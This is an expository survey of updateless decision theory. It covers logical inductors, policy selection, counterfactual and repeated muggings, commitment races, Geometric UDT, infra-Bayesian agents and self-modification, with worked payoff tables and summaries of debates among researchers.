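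Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Any statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Garrabrant and colleagues define it by comparing probabilities to prices in a market:

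1. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.
2. Each day, the algorithm sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so the price is the algorithm's probability for it.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time).
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited, judged by what the proved statements still allow.
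5. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it.

A trader can find mistakes in prices without knowing what a statement is about. If a claim and its negation each cost 40 cents, buying both costs 80 cents and pays $1. Traders also force the algorithm to learn statistical patterns. If it kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents for later and later digits of pi, a trader could buy every time and gain about 5 cents a share on average. So unless there is a fast way to predict the digits, that price must approach 10 cents, and the price of "this digit is odd" must approach 50 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches why the price of any one statement must eventually settle. If it kept swinging up and down, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

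Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists by writing one down, but it is far too slow to use. Its probabilities become good only in the long run, and no one can calculate how long that will take. It also doesn't make decisions. An agent could use it to do some of what Dai left to a "mathematical intuition", but this alone wouldn't make the agent pay Omega. Once the theorem prover shows that the digit is even, the price of "odd" falls towards zero, and an agent that acts on the latest prices keeps its $100.

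### Choosing a policy early

In the post about Sandy, abramdemski suggested treating mathematical discoveries like observations. The agent starts with many randomly generated theories, some contradictory, and models the search for contradictions as random. Each theory might have a 1/4 chance of being found contradictory at the first step, 1/8 at the second and so on, for a total of 1/2. A policy then assigns an action to every possible series of observations and search results. Contradictory worlds keep their weight in this scheme, but the probabilities are rough and invented.

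In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski used a logical inductor instead. Suppose the agent has to act on day n. It proceeds like this:

1. It runs the inductor only until an earlier day, f(n).
2. It considers a set of policies, each of which is a program that takes the inductor's later prices and returns an action.
3. It uses the prices on day f(n) to estimate the expected utility of each policy, and chooses the best.
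4. It runs the inductor on to day n, gives the new prices to the chosen policy, and takes the action that the policy returns.

The agent also tries out policies at occasional moments that the early prices can't predict, to learn what each policy leads to. This is how it learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem.

Suppose the digit in the mugging is too hard to calculate by day f(n). The early price of "odd" is then about 50 cents, so the agent chooses to pay if asked. By day n it knows that the digit is even, and it pays anyway. If Omega had instead offered a prize for naming the parity, the best policy would have been to name whichever parity later had the higher price, so the agent doesn't have to ignore what it learns.

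A good policy may use some discoveries and disregard others. Suppose that Omega pays $2 on an odd digit and asks for $1 on an even one, and that the agent can look up a clue that points to the right parity 75% of the time. Omega treats the clue as fixed when it forecasts the agent's choice. Always paying averages 50 cents. Paying only when the clue points to odd averages

½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = 62.5 cents

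so the agent should let the clue affect its choice, but not the digit.

### Out-computing the predictor

The method also solves the Agent Simulates Predictor puzzle. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can run the inductor only until some day between f(n) and n. The agent can run it until day n, so it can work out exactly what the predictor forecast, as if it were looking into a transparent box.

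An agent that acts on its latest beliefs works out the forecast and then takes both boxes. The predictor can't repeat the agent's whole calculation, but it can learn that the agent always takes both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000 and would have done better if it couldn't have worked out the forecast.

Demski's agent chooses its policy on day f(n), before it knows the forecast. If f(n) is early enough, the predictor has time to repeat this choice and respond to it. The agent can foresee this, so it compares:

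| Policy | Forecast | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, whatever the later calculation shows | one-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes, whatever the later calculation shows | two-boxing | $1,000 |

It chooses the first policy. Later it works out that the opaque box is full, and still takes only that box.

The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor uses its probabilities. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing, the agent should take one box with a probability just above 95%, which earns it almost $50 extra on average. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent should always take one box.

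### When to stop

Demski had no principled way to choose f and called the method a dirty trick. If the agent stops too early, the inductor's prices are still unreliable and may lead the agent to choose a foolish policy. If it stops too late, it already knows the digit or the forecast and behaves like an updateful agent. If f grows more slowly, the agent can pay on digits that are easier to calculate, but it takes longer to arrive at sensible policies.

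For some problems, there may be no day early enough for the agent to pick its policy. Suppose someone builds an agent but switches it on only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to never existing. To choose planting for this reason, it must pick its policy before it can infer that it exists. It can't do this if the inductor starts out with the agent's sense data or facts about the agent.

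One reader asked why the agent couldn't use an even earlier stage to decide how to choose its policy. Another answered that adding stages doesn't remove the problem, because the earliest stage would still have to decide with the worst beliefs. The agent has to stop after it has learned enough but before it has learned too much. To know which information to avoid, it would have to think about that information first, or be lucky in its prior. This is a good argument against a stopping rule that works everywhere, but one could still work well with the predictors an agent is likely to meet.

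Choosing f well doesn't help with Troll Bridge either. As long as f keeps growing, the early stage will eventually find the argument against crossing.

### Other ways to handle the digit

The discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* produced a rule for judging impossible suppositions by the length of proofs. Suppose the millionth digit is odd. "If it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" are then both provable, because the supposition is false. If the agent pays whenever Omega asks, the first statement has a short proof. The second has a much longer proof, because it requires calculating the digit to refute the supposition. Omega goes by the shorter proof and gives the agent the prize.

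This partly answers Soto, because Omega no longer has to find the calculation in the agent's code. If a short proof shows that the agent's method calculates pi correctly, then supposing that the digit is even also settles what the method returns. A method that is hard to prove correct would still be a problem. So would a digit that is easier to calculate than the agent's behaviour, because the shortest proof might then work by calculating the digit, and the agent could lose the prize however willing it was to pay. One reply was that the agent needn't pay on such an easy digit, since it would have known the answer before it could commit. But as Slepnev had pointed out, the choice of formal system can change which proof is shorter.

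Schmied suggests a way to avoid impossible worlds. Checking a digit takes many steps, and nobody can verify them all in a single moment, so the experience of recognising that the digit is even could be mistaken. An agent that seems to have proved the digit even may be deluded and living in a world where the digit is odd, and where it earns $10,000 because it is willing to pay.

How much this helps depends on how likely the delusion is. As with the coin, paying breaks even when that probability is about 1%. If the agent has checked its work and thinks the chance of error is one in a million, paying loses $99.99 on average. To make the delusion as likely as the truth, Omega would have to falsify the agent's calculation whenever the digit is odd, which brings back Soto's problem. Schmied regards that as a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one.

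A simpler approach is to update on calculations and stay updateless only about observations. Such an agent pays when Omega's mugging depends on a coin toss, but refuses when it depends on a digit of pi that the agent has already calculated. If the agent expects to face muggings that depend on digits, it can commit to paying beforehand or write a successor that pays. One supporter argued that this policy never discourages clear thinking, and admitted to being horrified by the mess that results from being updateless about logic.

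But if such an agent works out the forecast in Agent Simulates Predictor, it takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. It may therefore have a reason not to think the problem through, and this approach was supposed to prevent agents from having such reasons.

It is also hard to separate calculation from observation, since a person can work out a digit or read it off a calculator. One of Slepnev's readers imagined a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem, so that not knowing what is inside feels exactly like not knowing the answer. The philosopher W. V. Quine denied that there is a sharp line between truths of logic and truths of experience. Soto cites him but isn't sure that this matters in practice.

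### Do the other worlds have to be real?

Schmied's suggestion about mistaken calculations came up in a debate over his complaint that supporters of UDT and FDT don't state their metaphysics. He gives the example of an AI that someone blackmails immediately after creating it, before it has had time to commit to refusing. Refusing will leave it worse off in the world it sees. He thinks any explanation of why it should refuse has to make an unusual claim about reality, such as that other worlds matter as much as this one, or that the AI's own world may turn out to be impossible. He finds such claims plausible, but says that most people don't, and that arguing about which agents get more utility hides the real disagreement.

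Several readers replied that UDT needs no such claims. Under determinism, a CDT agent also considers actions that were never possible, but it need not believe in impossible worlds. People likewise use possible worlds in probability theory without claiming that they exist. On this view, the worlds in UDT's formula are only used to rank policies, and an action is good if the best policy prescribes it.

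Another reader compared refusing blackmail to poker, where the game-theoretic strategy can be to roll a die and fold on certain results, even if raising looks better. Nobody asks which other world benefits from the fold. But the comparison doesn't work, because a player who randomises between two moves in equilibrium has the same expected payoff from both and loses nothing by following the die, whereas the blackmailed AI does worse by refusing.

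The readers are right that an agent can do UDT's calculation without any view about which worlds exist. But Schmied asked why the AI should act on the result when it can see that refusing will hurt it.

This is even harder to answer for mathematical facts. Dai's default setting makes the heads world real, but it doesn't help with pi, because no mathematical structure contains a pi whose 10,000th digit is odd. One of Slepnev's readers similarly argued that an agent can care about different structures to different degrees, but a false statement about pi doesn't describe any structure for the agent to care about.

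An agent that pays after checking the digit therefore needs another reason to pay. It might suspect that the check was part of Omega's forecast, or believe that it should follow the policy that looked best before it did the calculation. DiGiovanni's updateful agent rejects that principle for coins and has no new reason to accept it for digits.

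## Repeated muggings and threats: how long to act on old beliefs

An agent that accepts a loss because of what it believed before a coin toss may have to accept the same loss again. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) adds a sequel to counterfactual mugging. A week after the agent pays, Omega returns and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. In the third week it asks again and says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in every week for which it predicted the agent would have paid on tails.

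### One toss, many payments

Suppose the agent can afford $100 a week and values every dollar equally. By its prior, each payment is worth $4,950, just as the first one was:

| Payments | Paid on tails | Received on heads | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| 2 | $200 | $20,000 | $9,900 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $49,500 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $495,000 |

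After 100 weeks, the agent is $10,000 poorer and knows it will never get anything back. But its case for paying in week 101 is as good as in week 1, because neither the prior nor the sums have changed. Under UDT, it therefore pays forever. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would come to feel foolish, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

If Omega tossed a new coin each week, an agent that always paid would lose about $5,000 and receive about $500,000 over 100 weeks, so it could see that its policy worked. If Omega instead demands money every week because of the same lost toss, the agent only ever sees losses.

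Demski mainly worries about where the prior comes from. The claim that UDT pays Omega assumes that the agent's prior matches the story. A real agent would have to learn that it was in such a story, so it would need a broad prior that gave some weight to many strange worlds. One of them might be Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for refusing Omega on Earth. If the prior gives Earth and Lizard World equal probability, a policy of paying once is worth ½ × $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards offer. If they offer more than $4,950, the agent refuses Omega, and no amount of evidence that it lives on Earth will change its mind. The lizards work much like No-mega, but Demski's more general point is that an agent with a broad prior may keep obeying imaginary creatures and never adapt to the world it is in.

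UDT doesn't always ignore evidence, though. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails. The coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some demonstration tosses. If Omega forecasts what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight tosses, the probability of another head is 9/10, so the agent pays. After ten heads in ten tosses, it is 11/12, so the agent refuses. But if Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

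### Letting the prior change

Demski proposes a remedy he calls Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time if it had updated until then. That earlier time has to keep moving forward without limit, so the agent eventually takes account of everything it learns. If the delay is a year, the agent pays Omega 52 times, or $5,200 in total, and then stops. If Omega instead tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because each toss is recent.

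Such an agent gives up dynamic consistency. Before the toss, it would have wanted to commit to paying forever, so it has a reason to bind itself. Demski considers the objection that UDT ignores evidence only when the prior contains a good reason to, and answers that such a reason is only as good as the prior. He then imagines people whose prior a machine will act on, and who have narrowed that prior down to two candidates but can't tell which is right. They would want the machine to find out rather than average over the two forever. Demski thinks that people are in the same position with their own priors. He doesn't insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and he leaves open whether some carefully chosen prior would let ordinary UDT learn without it.

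LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* covers any theory that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Macé, Clifton and Kollin introduced the idea in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), which concerns possibilities that an agent has never thought of. Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. The agent gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only the agent does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver is a perfect predictor that keeps going only if it predicts that the agent would then swerve. The agent therefore adopts a policy of never swerving and expects the predictor to swerve.

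To its surprise, the predictor keeps going. Only now does the agent realise that some drivers might be crazy and never swerve, whatever they forecast. It asks what probability, c, it should have given to this at the outset, and compares its policies again:

- never swerving: −10c
- swerving if the other driver keeps going: −1

An open-minded agent should swerve if c is above 1/10, so one that sets c at 5% will refuse to swerve even when it sees the other driver keep going. An updateful agent that sees this will always swerve, because −1 is better than −10.

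An open-minded agent can be manipulated. If the agent would set c at ½, a sane predictor can keep going just to make it consider that drivers might be crazy. The agent then swerves and gets −1, although it would have got 0 by being stubborn. It could ignore new ideas whenever they would let someone exploit it, but that policy is worth −5 under its revised prior. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid both problems, and prefer to accept some exploitation.

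In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one contributor to the original proposal explained that the proposal allowed an agent to revise its prior after thinking of new possibilities or reflecting on how to choose priors. Such an agent would have no reason to stop paying if it had already thought of both results of Omega's toss and saw no flaw in its prior. In Demski's version, ordinary facts eventually change the prior too.

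### Bargaining between hypotheses

Another way to limit the payments is to treat the two results of the toss as parties to a bargain. Demski gives a rough example in which the agent starts with $500 and Omega visits five times. Instead of the average of its final wealth on heads and on tails, the agent maximises the product:

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
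| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. Maximizing the product gives the Nash bargaining solution for two parties who would both get nothing if they failed to agree. This assumption matters because the tails side would reject any payment if it could keep its $500 by walking away. Demski admits that the heads side has nothing to offer the tails side, and imagines the payments as part of some larger bargain.

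He made the proposal precise in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out what an updateful agent would do, which serves as the fallback if bargaining fails. It then looks for the policy π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses, of

expected utility of π − expected utility of the fallback

His example is a powerful AI whose makers don't know whether human beings value rainbows or puppies. Each hypothesis has probability ½, and the AI will find out the answer within seconds of being switched on. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Ordinarily, UDT would have the AI find out and then make whatever people value. But suppose that each hypothesis is what Demski calls a nosy neighbour, which means that it gives equal weight to what the AI would do in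 the universe where the other hypothesis is true. The policies then score:

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whatever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A UDT agent always makes rainbows, even after learning that people want puppies. Under Geometric UDT, the fallback already gives the two hypotheses 100 and 90. Extra rainbows would mean fewer puppies, so neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, and the AI makes whatever people value.

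Under the bargain, the agent no longer maximises expected utility by its honest prior, and here it gives up 5 points. One reader thought this was simply a mistake, because people who really had nosy values would want rainbows everywhere if rainbows were easier to make. Demski replied that the bargain is better by people's true values, whatever those are. His figures show only that no hypothesis does worse than it would under an updateful agent. If people value rainbows, they get 100 from the bargain but 200 from UDT.

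Bargaining also fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so their gains can never both be positive, and the product no longer favours a trade that would help all the other hypotheses. The result can also depend on how the agent divides up its prior. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, the tails hypothesis blocks every payment to Omega. If "the coin is fair" counts as one hypothesis, paying gains it $4,950 each time, and the agent pays forever. Demski suggests weighting the hypotheses by their probabilities to reduce this dependence, but the tails hypothesis would still block every payment.

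### A threat that costs more than the theft

The payments to Omega look wasteful partly because nobody in the actual world benefits from them. Threats can require the same kind of sacrifice, with benefits that are easier to see. abramdemski and JoshuaFox give the example of Alice, who says that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. To put numbers on it, suppose that a theft costs Alice $10 and that punishing Bob would cost her another $20. Bob steals with probability 60% if he expects her to let it go, and 5% if he expects her to punish him. On average, her policies cost:

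- letting it go: 0.6 × $10 = $6
- punishing: 0.05 × ($10 + $20) = $1.50

If Bob steals anyway, UDT endorses punishing him, even though Alice can't undo the theft and punishing him raises her loss from $10 to $30. A CDT agent wouldn't punish him. Neither would an EDT agent, unless punishing Bob is evidence of some further benefit.

With these costs, the policy is worthwhile only if the threat brings the chance of theft below 20%, a third of what it would otherwise be. If Bob can't tell what sort of person Alice is, her policy doesn't deter him, and under UDT she should let the theft go.

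In standard game theory, Alice's policy of punishing and Bob's policy of not stealing form a Nash equilibrium. Bob would lose by stealing, and Alice wouldn't gain by changing her policy, since she never has to carry out the threat. But game theorists usually also require each player's strategy to be the best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach, a condition called subgame perfection. Once Bob has stolen, Alice does better by letting it go, so the equilibrium fails this test. *Credible Threats* (2025) describes refinements of this kind, which go back to work by Reinhard Selten, as ruling out "non-credible threats". The only outcome left is that Bob steals and Alice does nothing. UDT drops the requirement, so its followers can make credible threats that a CDT agent can't. Demski and colleagues mention nuclear deterrence as an example, because retaliating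 after an attack would leave the retaliator worse off and would no longer prevent anything.

### Racing to commit

Bob could also follow UDT. If he adopts a policy of stealing regardless of Alice's threat, the threat no longer deters him. If he still steals 60% of the time, punishing him costs her 0.6 × $30 = $18 on average, so she should drop the threat. Each of them does best if the other adapts.

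Chicken has the same structure. Macé and colleagues quote an earlier post on commitment races, which says "the first one to throw out their steering wheel wins". Suppose each agent expects that if it waits, the other will commit first and it will have to swerve, for a payoff of −1. If it commits immediately, it gets 0 if the other can still give way and −10 if the other has committed too. Committing is therefore better when the chance of a crash is below 10%. Two agents that both put that chance at 5% expect −0.5 from committing, so both commit and both get −10. With more time to think, each might have realised that the other was reasoning the same way. But they hurried to avoid thinking about each other's plans, because an agent that learns its opponent has committed will want to give way.

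Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that being updateless doesn't get agents out of this race. Yudkowsky objected in the discussion that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that this only moves the problem to the past self, which has to decide which later actions should depend on which discoveries. If it lets its choice depend on what the other driver does, it avoids crashes but can be exploited; otherwise, it may crash. No rule for deciding this works for every prior, so two agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

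One reader showed how the problem repeats itself. If my opponent gives way to a machine that never swerves, I should turn myself into such a machine. My opponent can reason the same way, so I shouldn't be someone who gives way to these machines. But then neither of us swerves and we crash, so neither giving way to the machines nor refusing to seems right.

Soto doubts that high intelligence is enough for agents to find a way to coordinate, though some people expect it to be. A machine that improves at Go beats humans more easily, but not copies of itself, because they improve too. He thinks bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, since smarter agents get better at both cooperating and cheating. He also doesn't think that the compromise of updating only on calculations would end the race, since some agents might not follow that rule and would then have an advantage over those who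 did. His argument doesn't establish how common such clashes would be, and he thinks most deliberation is probably safe.

### Dai's doubts

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that his theory was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he listed seven problems that, as far as he knew, nobody had solved:

- People seem to care about themselves in particular. Such preferences aren't stable when an agent reflects on them, and UDT just leaves them out.
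- Commitment races also arise in mathematical reasoning, and it is unclear how to make an agent updateless about mathematics.
- UDT treats different ways of reasoning about one's location as different preferences, but it is unclear where those preferences should come from.
- A few CDT agents in a population of UDT agents can do better than the majority.
- Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
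- UDT assumes that an agent has access to its own source code, which people don't have.
- Nobody knows how to define logical counterfactuals, or the corresponding conditionals, so that they lead to good decisions.

The problem of the CDT minority is easy to work through. Agents meet in random pairs to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody can tell who follows which theory. The payoffs are again 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. Let c be the proportion of CDT agents, who always defect. If the UDT agents cooperate, the average scores are:

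- UDT agents: 2(1 − c) + 0 × c = 2 − 2c
- CDT agents: 3(1 − c) + 1 × c = 3 − 2c

If the UDT agents all defected, everyone would get 1, so they should cooperate as long as c is below one half. When 10% of the population follows CDT, UDT agents average 1.8 and CDT agents average 2.8, so a CDT agent in this population would not want to adopt UDT. Dai found this troubling because an important argument for UDT was that other agents would want to switch to it.

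One reader called the result a special case of a familiar fact: you always benefit when others think your choice is tied to theirs and you know it isn't. Another thought the sizes of the groups explained it. If each group acts to benefit its own members, the larger group gains by cooperating and the smaller gains by exploiting the larger. Dai answered that the situation isn't symmetrical, because a few UDT agents among many CDT agents have no advantage. He also denied that UDT agents care about each other, since one would exploit another if it could do so without losing anything.

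A third reader thought that the minority benefits from having different code that nobody notices, and that a UDT agent with slightly unusual code might defect too. Dai hoped that small differences wouldn't have this effect. If they did, cooperation between UDT agents would matter little in practice, since real agents rarely have identical code. These replies only partly answer the objection. The CDT agents do well only because the others cooperate, and everyone would get 1 if they all switched to CDT, but that doesn't give any individual CDT agent a reason to switch to UDT.

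### Kosoy's defence and an experiment

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, was more optimistic. In the discussion under Dai's post, she argued that progress in learning theory supports the idea that UDT is "morally" correct, meaning that its basic intuition and many of its recommendations are right, even though none of the existing formal versions is. She didn't think the CDT minority counted against it, because no theory can do best against every opponent. In Chicken, for example, any sensible agent gives way to a rock, so a rock does better against a sensible agent than another sensible agent would.

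Dai replied that a rock isn't a decision theory, so nobody has to consider becoming a rock. Kosoy then described agents that begin by demanding their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands until some group can guarantee what its members demand. In a three-player version of the dilemma, identical agents of this kind all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate. A CDT agent could therefore switch to some version of this method without doing worse. While working out her answer, Kosoy withdrew an earlier claim that such agents always avoid wasteful outcomes. Dai still considered most of his problems far from solved.

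Kosoy's approach builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that can't describe the world with a single set of probabilities. The agent keeps several sets and judges each policy by the set under which that policy does worst. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent still adds their expected value to its later calculations as a fixed amount, which keeps its choices consistent with its original plan. Dai's algorithm gives a similar role to the worlds in which a UDT agent receives a different input.

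Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The clear box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. The agent chose a probability p of taking one box. The predictor knew p and had an accuracy α between 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and 1. The average payoff is

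10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

which rises with p when α is above 0.55. In runs averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that level and both boxes below it, and earned the best possible average. At an accuracy of 0.8, for example, one-boxing is worth $8 and two-boxing $3.

The experiment is weak evidence for UDT. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and only had to find the best value of p. They acknowledge that an EDT agent would also take one box. Since the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses, the problem can't test whether an agent should be updateless.

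Another of their tests shows what an agent gains and loses by preparing for the worst. The agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one that paid $1 with probability 0.7 and one that paid $1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better machine sometimes cost the agent $1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent started out believing there was a 1% chance of being in one, its median shortfall from the best possible policy was about $610, compared with about $10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent had the right prior, its shortfall was 40 cents, compared with about $40 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

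### Would the agent keep its own rule?

An agent can avoid breaking its plans without being updateless. Philosophers call a chooser sophisticated if she predicts what she will later refuse to do and plans around it. She knows she would refuse to pay Omega, so she never plans to pay, which makes her dynamically consistent. But Dai pointed out in the discussion of Soto's post that if she could, she would still rewrite herself before the toss into an agent that pays. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew calls a decision theory self-recommending if, by its own standards, it is among the theories one may use. Sophisticated choice seems to fail this test.

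Demski and colleagues ask when UDT passes a similar test, in which the agent can change how it will act in future. Their first result concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes a fair world, where only the agent's outward behaviour affects utility. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy that includes a self-modification, such as a robot rewiring its own circuits.
2. Another policy produces the same behaviour without the modification. The robot only pretends to rewire itself, and then acts as the rewired robot would have.
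3. Since the world is fair, both policies have the same expected utility.
4. So the agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies it.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because a UDT 1.1 agent settles all its choices in one calculation and never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. A UDT 1.0 agent makes each choice separately, but it may want to modify itself to avoid mistakes like the one in the $10/$20 game. If they assume that no such coordination problems arise, the UDT 1.0 agent has no reason to modify itself either, but that comes close to assuming that it already trusts its own decisions.

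The most developed result from Demski and colleagues assumes that the agent knows its later self will follow UDT 1.0, but not which action it will take. Each self-modification can change only one future choice, and knowing that one choice is optimal must not change which option is best in another. The agent must also rate its later choice as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and consider the assumption too strong. They only sketch their proofs, and haven't extended them to agents uncertain about mathematics.

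These results don't depend on the agent having a sensible prior. The first theorem applies even to an agent whose prior gives Lizard World a probability of ½, provided that the lizards reward behaviour and not code. Such an agent will refuse Omega on Earth and see no reason to change.

Cole Wyeth criticises UDT on similar grounds in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). A Bayesian agent with a mistaken prior can usually hope that evidence will correct it, but an updateless agent may follow a foolish policy forever because it was once wrong about the world, or even about mathematics. Wyeth also talked to many of the theory's supporters and found that they disagreed about how far back an agent should go to find its prior. Some would go back to before the agent existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. Wyeth asks why an agent that goes back only to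 when it knew the basic facts shouldn't simply make its commitments at that point. He thinks this is because no real agent can come up with every useful commitment at once, so UDT is partly a theory about limited computing power.

Wyeth's alternative, which LessWrong writers call Son of EDT, is an EDT agent that uses everything it now knows to choose policies for the future. It would commit to paying Omega if it foresaw the mugging, but it wouldn't honour commitments it had never thought of making. Wyeth admits that this is less tidy than UDT. EDT doesn't endorse itself, so the agent might rewrite itself many times and end up with a policy that nobody understands. If it could rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it would make its first changes while knowing almost nothing, and might lock in the same kind of mistake he objects to in UDT. He hopes an agent that had time to learn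 first would make more sensible changes.
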